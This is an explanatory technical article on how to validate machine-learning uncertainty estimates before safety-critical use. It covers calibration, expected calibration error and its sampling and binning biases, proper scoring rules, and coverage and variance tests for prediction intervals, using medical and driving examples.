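# Validating Uncertainty Estimates Before Safety-Critical Use

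## What does a model claim when it reports its uncertainty?

A machine-learning model learns from past examples to predict something new: whether a scan shows disease, how far away a cyclist is, which answer to an exam question is right. Many models attach to each prediction some indication of how far to trust it, and any procedure that produces such an indication is an *uncertainty estimator*. Validating one means comparing its reports with what actually happened, before a hospital or a carmaker relies on them. The comparison needs *held-out test data*: cases with recorded outcomes that the developers kept away from the model while they built it. (A model can more or less memorise its training examples, so its errors there reveal little about its errors on the next patient.)

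### The forms a report can take

The most familiar form of uncertainty estimate is a *class probability*. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) describes a model that estimates the chance of retinal disease, say 80%, from a scan of a patient's eye. Such a model typically spreads a total of 100% over a fixed list of answers, even when none of them fits. In the paper's example, a network that reads handwritten zip codes still divides 100% among the ten digits when the image shows a squashed bug. Models are also trained mainly to give correct answers. Training penalises confident mistakes to some extent, but nothing guarantees that a prediction scored at 99.9% is safer than one scored at 95%.

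A model reports its uncertainty about a quantity as an *error bar* or *interval*. For example, a driving system might estimate that a cyclist is 24 metres ahead, with a 95% interval from 22 to 27 metres. About 95 of every 100 such intervals should contain the true distance, and the share that do is called the *coverage*. For categories, a model can report a *prediction set*, which is a list of possible answers. Given a chest X-ray, it might return "pneumonia or heart failure" instead of a single diagnosis. Such sets should contain the right answer at a stated rate, such as 90% of the time. The interval gets wider, or the set gets larger, as the model's uncertainty increases.

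A user can ask a language model how sure it is of an answer. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked each of six models 2,000 medical exam questions, then showed each model its own answer and asked for a certainty score from 0 to 100. The score is generated text, and it becomes a probability only because the researchers divide it by 100 and treat it as one. They caution that some models may just use the scale more conservatively than others.

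Finally, a model can report a *second-order distribution*, a spread of possible probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose a model gives two patients the same 20% risk of stroke. It has thousands of records resembling the first patient, so the plausible values run from 19% to 21%. It has only a handful resembling the second, so they run from 5% to 50%. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, borrow a similar example from weather forecasting, in which a forecaster can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can estimate it at 20% and be very unsure of that estimate.

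### The chance behind the number

All of these reports concern the *true conditional probability* p(y|x), which is the real chance of an outcome y given the model's input x. Two patients with identical inputs have the same p(y|x), even if one turns out to be ill and the other healthy.

A model's reported probability depends on the input it was given. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, discusses the 87% risk of breast cancer that doctors reported to the actor Angelina Jolie. The figure presumably came from data on women with a particular genetic mutation. Doctors who grouped women differently could have arrived at a different number without anyone making a mistake. Höltgen concludes that all probabilities, including the supposedly objective ones, depend on a model. Validation needs only the weaker claim that a patient's risk is undefined until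 we specify which information about her counts.

Fixing x also separates two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is the uncertainty about y that remains even when p(y|x) is known exactly. *Epistemic* uncertainty is uncertainty about p(y|x) itself. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili would give even odds on both, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word. In a clinic, a blurred scan that fits two diagnoses equally well leaves aleatoric uncertainty. A model trained on three cases of a disease has epistemic uncertainty about it.

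However, the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the setup. Adding a blood test to x may fully separate two diagnoses that overlapped on the scan, removing uncertainty that looked irreducible. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, therefore call the split a modelling convention and not a property of the data. The usual shorthand for epistemic uncertainty, whatever more data would remove, can also mislead. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) identifies ignorance that only data from a different source can remove, however much more is collected from the same one. A hospital with a single scanner might be in this position, because its own images, however many, may never show whether a faint shadow comes from the tissue or from the machine.

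### One patient, one outcome

A model's probabilities are *calibrated* if they agree with observed frequencies. Of the eye scans that get 80%, about 80% should turn out to show disease. Writing q(x) for the reported probability, and Y = 1 for "the event happened", the condition is

P(Y = 1 | q(X) = v) = v, for every value v that the model reports.

People settle for this condition on groups of cases because a single outcome usually can't show whether a reported probability was right. If a model reports an 80% chance of disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the report was not necessarily wrong, since that outcome is possible whether the chance was 60%, 80% or 95%. Unlike a coin toss, the five years after a patient's cancer diagnosis can't be repeated to estimate the probability. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains that each real input typically comes with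 a single observed outcome, which does not reveal p(y|x).

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) raises a further difficulty. Suppose it is already determined which half of a group of patients will survive and which half will die, but no feasible computation on their records can tell the two halves apart. A predictor that gives every patient a 50% chance of survival then describes the group as well as any observer could. No observer could distinguish this case from one in which a fair coin toss decided each patient's survival. Outcomes alone therefore cannot show whether the true probabilities are all 0 and 1 or something in between.

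One old way out is to sort people into types and count. With a few coarse facts, such as age and the shape of a tumour's boundary, many patients share a type, and the fraction who survive is a perfectly good meaning for "probability". But modern models take in things like genome-wide risk factors, as Dwork and colleagues observe, and then each patient is a type of one. Evaluators therefore have to pool patients who differ, most often by putting together everyone who got a similar reported probability. (The alternative is to simulate the cases, so that the chances are known by construction, which is what Dai and colleagues do.)

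A pooled check measures how reliable such results are on average, but the patient wants to know how reliable the result is in her particular case, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, rank several levels of calibration for medical risk models by strictness. The strictest requires the correct risk for every possible combination of patient characteristics. They call that goal "utopic" and advise against aiming for it.

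### The forecaster who gives everyone 10%

Calibration is easy to achieve. If 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, a forecaster can give every patient a 10% risk without examining any of them and still be perfectly calibrated, because exactly 10% of the patients given that risk are ill.

Another forecaster reads a blood test before giving each patient a risk. She gives 100 patients a risk of 55%, and 55 of them are ill; she gives the other 900 a risk of 5%, and 45 of them are ill. She is also perfectly calibrated. Unlike a flat 10% for every patient, her forecasts are useful to a doctor, yet both forecasters get a perfect score on a calibration check. As Höltgen puts it, calibration "tells you how many events will occur, without telling you which ones". Statisticians call the quality that calibration misses *sharpness* or *refinement*. Medical researchers usually measure a closely related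 quality, *discrimination*, which is whether people who have the disease get higher risks than people who do not.

A model's probabilities can also be informative but badly calibrated. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and state its chance for each. On the 87 problems that survived an audit, its estimates averaged 62%, which predicts about 54 solutions, but it found only 9. The estimates were still informative, since it solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher and only 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use them to choose where to start, but would be badly misled by taking them as the actual chances of success. Keeping only highly rated problems tends to select a model's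 overestimates, but the result still shows miscalibration, because calibration has to hold at every value the model reports.

### What people want from the number

A probability is useful mainly because it helps people decide when to act. Höltgen uses the example of an umbrella. Suppose carrying one on a dry day causes 1 unit of annoyance and getting soaked without one causes 3. If the chance of rain is p, the average annoyance is 1 − p with the umbrella and 3p without it, so carrying it is better whenever p is above 0.25. The same arithmetic sets a threshold for a biopsy or for emergency braking, with very different harms. Because these decisions depend on the value of p, ranking cases correctly is not enough. Rudner and Toner compare a patient with a 0.1% chance of retinal disease and one with a 30% chance. Neither counts as "likely diseased", but a doctor would probably treat them differently,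 which makes sense only if the 30% is roughly accurate.

The other use is to decide when the machine should hand over to a person. A car could sound an alarm in a situation it cannot handle. Boie and colleagues suggest sending a language model's answer to a clinician whenever its stated confidence falls below some limit. A higher limit catches more wrong answers but also holds back more right ones, so no single limit suits every use. Here the kind of uncertainty starts to matter, because a specialist can help a lot with a disease the model has hardly seen, but much less with a scan that would be ambiguous to anyone.

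Both uses fail if the number is wrong, and a wrong number can be worse than none. A model that is 95% confident in a wrong answer provides what Gillis and Trappenberg call false assurance, and users may not question it. In medicine, the harm can be defined exactly by comparing the model with two policies a doctor could follow without it, treating everyone or treating no one. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that a model beats treating no one only if the actual event rate among the patients it flags is above the treatment threshold, and beats treating everyone only if the actual rate among the remaining patients is below that threshold.

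Suppose a clinic treats patients whose predicted risk is above 20%, and its model doubles every risk. The clinic then treats 100 patients whose predicted risk is 24% but whose real risk is 12%. Of these, 12 need treatment and 88 do not. A 20% threshold implies that the harm of an unnecessary treatment is a quarter of the benefit of a necessary one (0.2 divided by 0.8), so the net benefit is 12 − 88/4 = −10. Treating nobody would give a net benefit of zero, so the clinic would have done better without the model.

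Van Calster and colleagues cite a validation study of two British scores for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, on 2 million patients. The two ranked patients about equally well, with NICE Framingham very slightly ahead of QRISK2-2011. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, against 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2. A user who compared only rankings would therefore have picked the score that leads to overtreatment, though this doesn't show that NICE Framingham was worse than no score at all. Overestimates can also do harm when no threshold is involved. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model that overstates the chance of a live birth after IVF, and so gives false hope to couples already under strain.

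### From rain to neural networks

Weather forecasters worked much of this out first, partly because they make a forecast every day and learn the outcome by the next. In 1950 Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed scoring a forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The Brier score is still widely used. The meteorologist Frederick Sanders reported in 1963 that even inexperienced forecasters could be calibrated, except at extreme probabilities. He also split Brier's score into a part for calibration and a part for sharpness, so the problem of the flat 10% was known by then. The statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg developed the theory of refinement in 1983.

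Meanwhile, psychologists were testing ordinary people on general-knowledge questions and finding that most were overconfident. Sarah Lichtenstein, Baruch Fischhoff and Lawrence Phillips reviewed research up to 1980 and found that training helped only to a limited extent.

In the 1990s, David MacKay and Radford Neal worked out ways to treat a neural network's weights as uncertain quantities. Methods that needed less computation followed in the 2010s, including training several networks and measuring how much they disagree. In 2017, Chuan Guo and colleagues showed that modern networks were accurate but tended to be overconfident, and testing calibration became standard. This happened more slowly in medicine, where Van Calster and colleagues wrote in 2019 that researchers still assessed calibration far less often than discrimination.

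Since about 2022, researchers have asked the same questions about language models and the confidence they state in words or numbers, and the answers vary widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-choice questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Five of the 15 got a worse Brier score than a guesser who picks answers at random and always reports 25% confidence, which is equivalent to always forecasting the base rate.

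## How is calibration measured for a classifier, and how far can the number be trusted?

No real classifier is exactly calibrated, so evaluators measure how far its predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies, usually as a single number. That number also depends on how much test data they have and how they group it, sometimes more than on the model.

### From a list of predictions to one number

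Most evaluations begin with a *reliability diagram*, a plot that weather forecasters were already using in the 1970s. Suppose a model chooses among several diagnoses. For each held-out case, the evaluator records the model's confidence, which is the probability it gave to its top answer, and whether that answer was right. She sorts the cases into *bins* of similar confidence, such as 0.9 to 1.0, and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation, and an overconfident model's points lie below it.

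The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (n_k / n) × |accuracy_k − confidence_k|

Here n_k is the number of cases in bin k and n is the total. Take 1,000 predictions in three bins:

| Cases | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of cases × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
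| 300 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.041, so confidence and accuracy differ by about four percentage points on average. The model is overconfident in the first two bins and underconfident in the third. Without the absolute value, the third bin would partly cancel the first two, and the total would be 0.021.

An ECE computed this way covers only the top answer. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a system that assigns a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of many other conditions. The usual ECE includes the 50% but leaves out the 10%, which may matter more to the doctor. Evaluators can avoid this by computing a separate calibration error for each diagnosis.

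A model can get a low ECE without distinguishing between cases, just as the forecaster who gave everyone 10% was perfectly calibrated. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that a highly accurate model can get a deceptively low ECE by always reporting high confidence, but still includes the metric because earlier work used it as a standard baseline.

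### Why a perfectly calibrated model gets a positive error

Suppose a bin holds 100 cases, all with confidence 0.9, and the model's true accuracy on such cases is 90%. The standard deviation of its measured accuracy is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, so 87 or 93 right answers would be unremarkable. Either result adds a gap of 0.03 to the ECE, which uses absolute values, so chance errors in opposite directions can't cancel. For a roughly normal error with standard deviation σ, the average absolute size is σ√(2/π), or about 0.024 here, so a perfectly calibrated model appears to be off by more than two percentage points on average.

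*Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi, 2026) calls this upward bias *folding*, because the negative half of the error distribution folds over onto the positive half. It distorts small gaps most, so it affects the best-calibrated models most. In the paper's illustration, a true gap of 0.010 is measured as 0.025 on average, while a true gap of 0.045 is measured as 0.047.

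One study showed how a small test set can inflate measured calibration error, using records of 40,830 heart-attack patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days. The researchers fitted a risk model to 8,830 of the patients and tested it on random samples of the rest, using a measure similar to ECE but with a smooth curve instead of bins. The average error was 0.013 with 500 test patients and 0.0044 with 32,000. The model and the patient population were the same throughout, so the difference comes from sample size. A perfectly calibrated model would have scored about 0.012 with 500 patients, so the smaller test could hardly distinguish this model from a perfect one. The same bias can make a model look worse calibrated for a minority group because the group is small, which complicates *multicalibration*, the requirement that a model be calibrated within many groups at once.

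Detecting small calibration errors takes a large test set. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) simulated tests for miscalibration that allowed a 5% false alarm rate. Detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500 cases, as in many clinical test sets, the tests could reliably detect only errors above 10%.

### What the bins do to the answer

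Using more bins leaves fewer cases in each, so each bin's measured accuracy is noisier. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 cases a confidence very close to 0.9. If the evaluator puts them all in one bin, the expected ECE is about 0.008. With ten bins of 100 it is 0.024, and with a hundred bins of ten it is about 0.07.

Using fewer bins causes the opposite problem, because real gaps between confidence and accuracy can cancel inside a bin. For example, a bin from 0.9 to 1.0 might contain 100 cases with confidence 0.91, of which 99 are right, and 100 with confidence 0.99, of which 91 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though every probability in it is off by 0.08. Kumar and colleagues proved that for any choice of bins and any model with continuous scores, some possible pattern of outcomes gives a binned error of zero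 and a true error of at least 0.49.

They also looked for the effect in practice, with an image classifier tested on 25,000 pictures from the ImageNet collection. With 15 bins, then the usual number, its calibration error appeared to be about 0.02. Finer bins gave at least twice that, and they judged the increase statistically significant. (An estimate that climbs as bins are added is not proof of hidden gaps by itself, since noise climbs too.)

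Sampling noise pushes the ECE up and cancellation pushes it down, so Futami and Fujisawa (2024) point out in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* that it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true error. They show that when the true frequencies change smoothly with the score, the number of bins that best balances the two effects grows as the cube root of the number of test cases. A thousand times as much data therefore calls for only ten times as many bins. The remaining error is inversely proportional to the same cube root, so halving it takes eight times as much data.

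The type of bin also matters. *Equal-width* bins each cover the same range of confidence, while *equal-mass* bins each hold the same number of cases. Modern classifiers are often very confident, so most cases land in the top equal-width bin and the others are nearly empty. Roelofs and colleagues tested the effect of bin type by fitting curves to the confidence and accuracy of ten image classifiers and generating artificial test sets from those curves, for which they could calculate the true calibration error. Equal-mass bins gave the less biased estimate throughout, although equal-width bins were the common practice.

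### Corrections to the binned estimate

The *debiased* estimator, which meteorologists developed in 2012, subtracts the noise that chance would produce. It works with squared gaps, because the expected squared gap is exactly the true squared gap plus the variance of the noise. Each bin contributes

(confidence_k − accuracy_k)² − accuracy_k (1 − accuracy_k) / (n_k − 1),

again weighted by its share of the cases. In the worked example, the square root of the average squared gap is 0.043 before the correction and 0.037 after it. Kumar and colleagues proved that the correction saves a lot of data. The number of cases needed for a given accuracy grows with the square root of the number of bins, instead of with the number of bins itself.

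Debiasing does not fix cancellation inside bins, so Kumar and colleagues proposed changing the model. Their method adjusts the model's probabilities with a smooth curve and then rounds them to a short fixed list of values. All the cases in a bin then have the same reported probability, so no opposite gaps are left to cancel. The predictions lose a little detail as a result.

Roelofs and colleagues instead use the data to set the number of bins. Their *monotone sweep* starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. It assumes that higher confidence goes with higher accuracy, so that any dip is noise. In their simulations, both the sweep and the debiased estimator did better than ordinary ECE. The sweep was the better of the two for miscalibrated models and the debiased estimator for perfectly calibrated ones, but an evaluator doesn't know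 in advance which kind she has. When they used ECE to choose the best recalibration method for each of the ten classifiers, they chose correctly for three, compared with seven when they used the sweep. They suggested that the bias may have affected the conclusions of earlier studies, including the 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues on overconfident networks.

Other estimators smooth the data instead of sorting cases into bins. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes one, *smooth ECE*, which averages the difference between outcome and probability over cases with similar probabilities, giving nearer ones more weight. It sets the width of the averaging window equal to the error estimate itself, so nobody has to choose it. Smoothing removes arbitrary bin edges, but taking the absolute value of a noisy curve still counts noise in either direction as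 error, which inflates the estimate. Sadatsafavi and colleagues correct for this by solving for the true gaps that would, on average, produce the observed ones. On the 500 heart-attack patients, their best correction cut the estimate from 0.013 to 0.0067, still above the full sample's estimate of about 0.004.

### Measuring calibration without bins

A model with continuous scores rarely gives two cases the same score, so an evaluator usually sees at most one outcome at each value. The true frequencies could vary sharply between neighbouring scores, and the evaluator couldn't detect it from the data. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) show in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that for every estimator there are situations in which its average estimate is wrong by a fixed amount, however large the test set. Every published calibration error for such a model therefore relies on an assumption,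 usually that the frequencies don't fluctuate sharply with the score.

Chatterjee and Barber's own estimator, *rankECE*, has no bins or other settings to choose. The evaluator sorts the cases by predicted probability, subtracts each probability from the outcome (1 or 0), multiplies each difference by the next case's, and averages the products. Chance errors cancel because the products keep their signs. Suppose two neighbours both have a predicted probability of 0.8. If the event happens in both cases, the product is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If it happens in only one, the product is −0.16, and if it happens in neither, the product is 0.64. These average to zero when the true chance is 0.8. When it is 0.7, they average to 0.01, the square of the 0.1 gap between the predicted and true chances.

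The expected value of rankECE is zero for a perfectly calibrated model and never exceeds the true squared calibration error. This expected value can be lower than the true error, but only slightly unless the frequencies fluctuate a lot. Chatterjee and Barber also used rankECE to build a statistical test of perfect calibration. On Amazon product reviews, rankECE tracked the calibration error of four language classifiers more closely than binned estimates did, but the reference value for the comparison was itself a debiased binned estimate from 50,000 reviews.

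An estimate that may be too low is of limited use for showing that a model's calibration error is small. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) derives upper limits on the error that hold with a stated probability. Its preferred method adds a small random amount to each of the model's scores. This ensures that the observed frequencies vary smoothly with the score, so the method doesn't have to assume that they do. In three classification tasks, the model still ranked cases almost as well as before. But it took about ten million cases to pin the error down to within one or two percentage points. The paper also tests the ordinary ECE on four artificial examples. The ECE did very well on three, but on the fourth it stayed badly wrong no matter how much data was added.

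### Log loss and the Brier score

Another approach is to give each prediction a penalty and average the penalties, which requires no grouping at all. If a model reports probability q for an event, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the two most common penalties are

Brier score = (q − y)²
log loss = −ln q if the event happens, −ln(1 − q) if it does not.

A forecast of 80% gets a Brier score of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The corresponding log losses are 0.22 and 1.61. The two scores differ most on confident mistakes, where the Brier score can't exceed 1 but the log loss grows without limit as the probability forecast for the actual outcome approaches zero.

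Both are *proper scoring rules*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the true chance is p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when q = p. The absolute error |q − y| lacks this property. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% does best under it by reporting 100%.

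The average score mixes several qualities, and statisticians separate them into three parts. For each reported probability q, let c be the frequency with which the event happens among the cases that received q, and let b be its frequency overall. Then

average Brier score = average of (q − c)² − average of (c − b)² + b(1 − b).

The first part is calibration error. The second is discrimination, which lowers the penalty. The last is the uncertainty that comes with the base rate, and no forecaster can change it. The two calibrated forecasters who faced 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, show how the parts combine. Add a third, who reads the same blood test as the second but reports 75% and 15% instead of 55% and 5%:

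| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 55% and 5% | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.090 | 0.0675 |
| 75% and 15% | 0.013 | 0.0225 | 0.090 | 0.0805 |

The third forecaster beats the first on the Brier score, although it is the only miscalibrated one of the three. Log loss splits in the same way, but in different units. Always forecasting 10% gives a log loss of 0.325, and the calibrated blood test gives 0.247.

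Scores from different datasets are not comparable because the base-rate term differs between them. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) examines forecasts of solar flares, for which the base-rate term is 0.211 under the Brier score and 0.614 under log loss. A Brier score of 0.15 would show skill at forecasting those flares, but on the 1,000 patients it would be much worse than the score from predicting 10% for everyone.

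Evaluators can't calculate the three parts directly, since c is unknown, so they estimate them by recalibrating. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, sort the cases by predicted probability and merge neighbouring groups wherever the observed frequency falls as the predicted probability rises. This chooses the bins automatically, and the frequencies in the merged groups serve as corrected probabilities. How much they improve the score is the estimated calibration error, and the procedure works for any proper scoring rule. Because it fits the correction to the same outcomes it then scores, it partly fits noise and tends to overstate the error.

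*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) removes that bias by learning the correction on four fifths of the test data and measuring the improvement on the remaining fifth, then rotating. If events with a reported probability of 80% happen 70% of the time, the correction lowers those probabilities and the score improves. A poor correction can only reduce the expected improvement, so the estimate tends to be too low. The paper also extends the method from squared gaps to the absolute gaps that ECE is meant to measure, where the correction only has to move each probability in the right direction. In tests where the true error was known, V-ECE recovered a median 84% of it for two-way classifiers.

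### Why a good score does not give the distance to the truth

What matters to a single patient is the distance between q and her own p(y|x), not the pooled frequency c. The algebra for the Brier score shows what stands in the way of measuring it:

average of (q − p)² = average Brier score − average of p(1 − p).

An evaluator can measure the Brier score but doesn't know the last term, the aleatoric uncertainty. The calibrated blood-test forecaster scored 0.0675. If patients with identical records fall ill at random, at exactly the rates she reports, her distance from the truth is zero. If the records determine who is ill and she has overlooked the relevant detail, the whole 0.0675 is error, and her probabilities are typically off by 26 percentage points. Her Brier score would be the same in both cases, and her calibration would be perfect.

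An evaluator can learn which of two models is closer to the true probabilities, on average and in squared distance, without learning how close either one is. When both models are tested on the same cases, the unknown term in their expected Brier scores is the same and cancels out of the difference, so the model with the better expected score is the closer one.

### What to report

A calibration error means little without the number of test cases and the method used to compute it. The method includes whether the error covers only the top answer or every class, how many bins there were, whether they had equal width or equal mass, and whether the evaluator applied a correction. It is best to settle these choices before looking at the results, since trying several and keeping the lowest error would make almost any model look better. The Brier score or log loss should be reported too, along with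 the same score for a forecaster who always gives the base rate.

The most useful addition is a reference value for the ECE of a calibrated model. The evaluator keeps the model's confidences, simulates outcomes so that a case with confidence 0.95 is correct with probability 0.95, and computes the ECE in the same way. Repeating this a thousand times shows which values chance alone produces. For the worked example, the average is about 0.015, and the value exceeds 0.03 only about once in fifty runs, so the observed 0.041 is good evidence of miscalibration. With only 100 cases, a calibrated model would average about 0.047, so an ECE of 0.041 would be no evidence of miscalibration.

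The usual way to put an interval around the ECE is the *bootstrap*, which draws new samples from the test cases with replacement and recomputes the error each time. Sadatsafavi and colleagues point out that folding affects every one of these samples, so the interval sits too high and can never include zero, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. They suggest correcting for folding within each sample, but nobody has yet checked how often the resulting intervals contain the true value.

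A separate confidence interval for each bin is simpler and often more informative. In the worked example, the 95% intervals for accuracy run from 0.87 to 0.93 in the first bin, from 0.73 to 0.83 in the second and from 0.58 to 0.72 in the third. Only the first interval excludes the model's confidence, so the data clearly show overconfidence at 0.95, while the equally large gap at 0.60 could be chance.

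## How are error bars and prediction intervals checked?

An evaluator checks whether the errors are as large as the model predicted. She can't just count correct answers, as she could with diagnoses, because a predicted blood pressure or distance is nearly always off by some amount. The tests depend on whether the model outputs an interval or a single value with a standard deviation.

### Coverage and width

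Suppose a model's 95% intervals contain 930 of 1,000 true values, so coverage is 93%. Chance would usually move that figure by only about 0.7 percentage points, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

An estimator can achieve good coverage without distinguishing between patients, just as the forecaster who gave everyone 10% achieved good calibration. In one collection of surgical records used in *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025), systolic blood pressure averages 115 mmHg with a standard deviation of 19. If the values are roughly normal, an estimator that reports an interval of 78 to 153 for every patient will cover about 95% of them. Coverage therefore means little without the average width of the intervals.

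The *interval score* combines width and coverage. For a 95% interval, it is the width plus 40 times the distance by which the true value falls outside the interval. An interval from 100 to 140 scores 40 if the true value is 120, and 240 if it is 145. Lower is better. The score is proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by giving an interval that the true value really has a 2.5% chance of falling below and a 2.5% chance of falling above.

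### Two tests of a standard deviation

Suppose a model reports a standard deviation u for each prediction, and the prediction's error is E. If the errors average zero, E² should equal u² on average. One test compares the mean squared error with the mean predicted variance, which is the average of u². Another divides each error by the standard deviation reported for that prediction to get a *z-score*, z = E/u, and checks that the mean of z² is 1.

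The two tests can give different results. Suppose a model's cases fall into two halves:

| Cases | Predicted variance | Squared error | Squared z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Second half | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.125 |

The model passes the first test exactly, even though its errors are twice the reported standard deviation in the first half of the cases and only 0.5 times it in the second. The first test misses this because it doesn't compare each error with its own reported uncertainty, so shuffling the variances among the cases wouldn't change the result. The z-score test does compare them and gives 2.125, which is far from 1.

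But the mean squared z-score is also an average. If the squared errors in the first half were 1.75 instead of 4, it would be 1, even though the uncertainty estimates would still be wrong in both halves. Coverage can also hide the problem. If the errors in the table's example are normally distributed, the model's 50% intervals contain the true value for 26% of cases in the first half and 82% in the second. Overall coverage is 54%, close to the 50% target. The 95% intervals cover only 84% of cases overall, so it helps to check several levels.

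### Sorting by reported uncertainty

Evaluators can prevent some of this cancellation by sorting the cases into bins of similar reported uncertainty. In each bin, they compare the root mean squared error with the root of the mean predicted variance. A plot of one against the other should follow the diagonal, as in a reliability diagram. The *expected normalised calibration error* (ENCE) is the average gap between the two across bins, as a fraction of the reported uncertainty. In the example with two halves, the gaps are 100% and 50%, so the ENCE is 0.75.

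Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, compared such plots with three popular statistics on chemical data. They trained nine models on 100 to 150,000 molecules to predict how a substance divides between an oily liquid and water, and tested them on 5,000 other molecules. One of the statistics, the *miscalibration area*, compares coverage at every level with what a normal distribution predicts. It was 0.01 or less for seven of the nine models, which is almost perfect. But the plots showed that those seven understated small uncertainties and overstated large ones. For each one-unit rise in reported uncertainty, the typical error rose by only 0.55 to 0.69 units.

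They also tested log loss, which for a numerical prediction depends on the probability density the model assigned to the true value. On a second dataset, which covers the energy needed to remove an electron from metal compounds, one network greatly overstated its larger uncertainties. It still passed both checks, because its log loss was close to a calibrated model's and the variance of its z-scores was 1.03.

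The third statistic was the rank correlation between reported uncertainty and the size of the error. Even a perfect estimator gets a low value, because cases with large uncertainties often have small errors by chance. When Rasmussen and colleagues simulated errors from exactly correct standard deviations between 0.5 and 1.5, the correlation was only 0.31. The correlation also depends on the test cases. One toy model scored 0.05 on inputs from its training range, and 0.65 when a third of the inputs came from outside it.

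### Sorting by something else

Sorting cases by predicted uncertainty can't expose every error. Suppose a model reports a standard deviation of 10 mmHg for every patient, but the true figure is 5 for younger patients and 13 for older ones, in equal numbers. Every case lands in the same bin, and the average variance is about right. Evaluators have to sort by age to see that the error bars are too wide for younger patients and too narrow for older ones. In medicine, they could also sort by signal quality or device type.

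The groups should be defined by something known before the outcome. Bench and colleagues also tested classifiers for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and split the results by the true diagnosis. One of the best-calibrated classifiers had an ECE of 0.05 overall, but 0.18 among recordings without the condition and 0.26 among those with it. This shows that its performance differed between the groups, but even a perfectly calibrated model can score badly when results are split this way. The forecaster who gives everyone a 10% risk is 90% confident that each patient is healthy, so she is wrong about every patient who is ill.

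### When a few cases dominate the average

Squared quantities are sensitive to extreme values. If 999 cases have a predicted variance of 1 and one has a variance of 1,000, that single case nearly doubles the mean variance. The size of that case's error then largely determines whether the model passes the variance test. The z-score test divides the error by its large standard deviation, so the case has no more influence than any other.

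*Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (Pernot, 2024) compared the variance test and the z-score test on nine published sets of predictions about molecules and materials. Each set had 2,040 to 13,885 cases, and other researchers had already recalibrated the uncertainties. A set passed a test if the 95% confidence interval, computed by bootstrap, contained the test's target value. The tests disagreed on five of the nine sets, three of which passed only the variance test and two only the z-score test. Removing the 5% of cases with the largest uncertainties brought the two tests' results notably closer for three of those five sets.

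Pernot then simulated sets of 5,000 perfectly calibrated predictions, which a sound test should reject 5% of the time. When very large uncertainties were common, the variance test rejected more than 20% of the sets, while the z-score test stayed at 5%. When the errors had *heavy tails*, meaning that extreme errors were much more common than in a normal distribution, both tests sometimes rejected 30% or more. Binning by uncertainty does not fix this, because each bin can still contain extreme errors.

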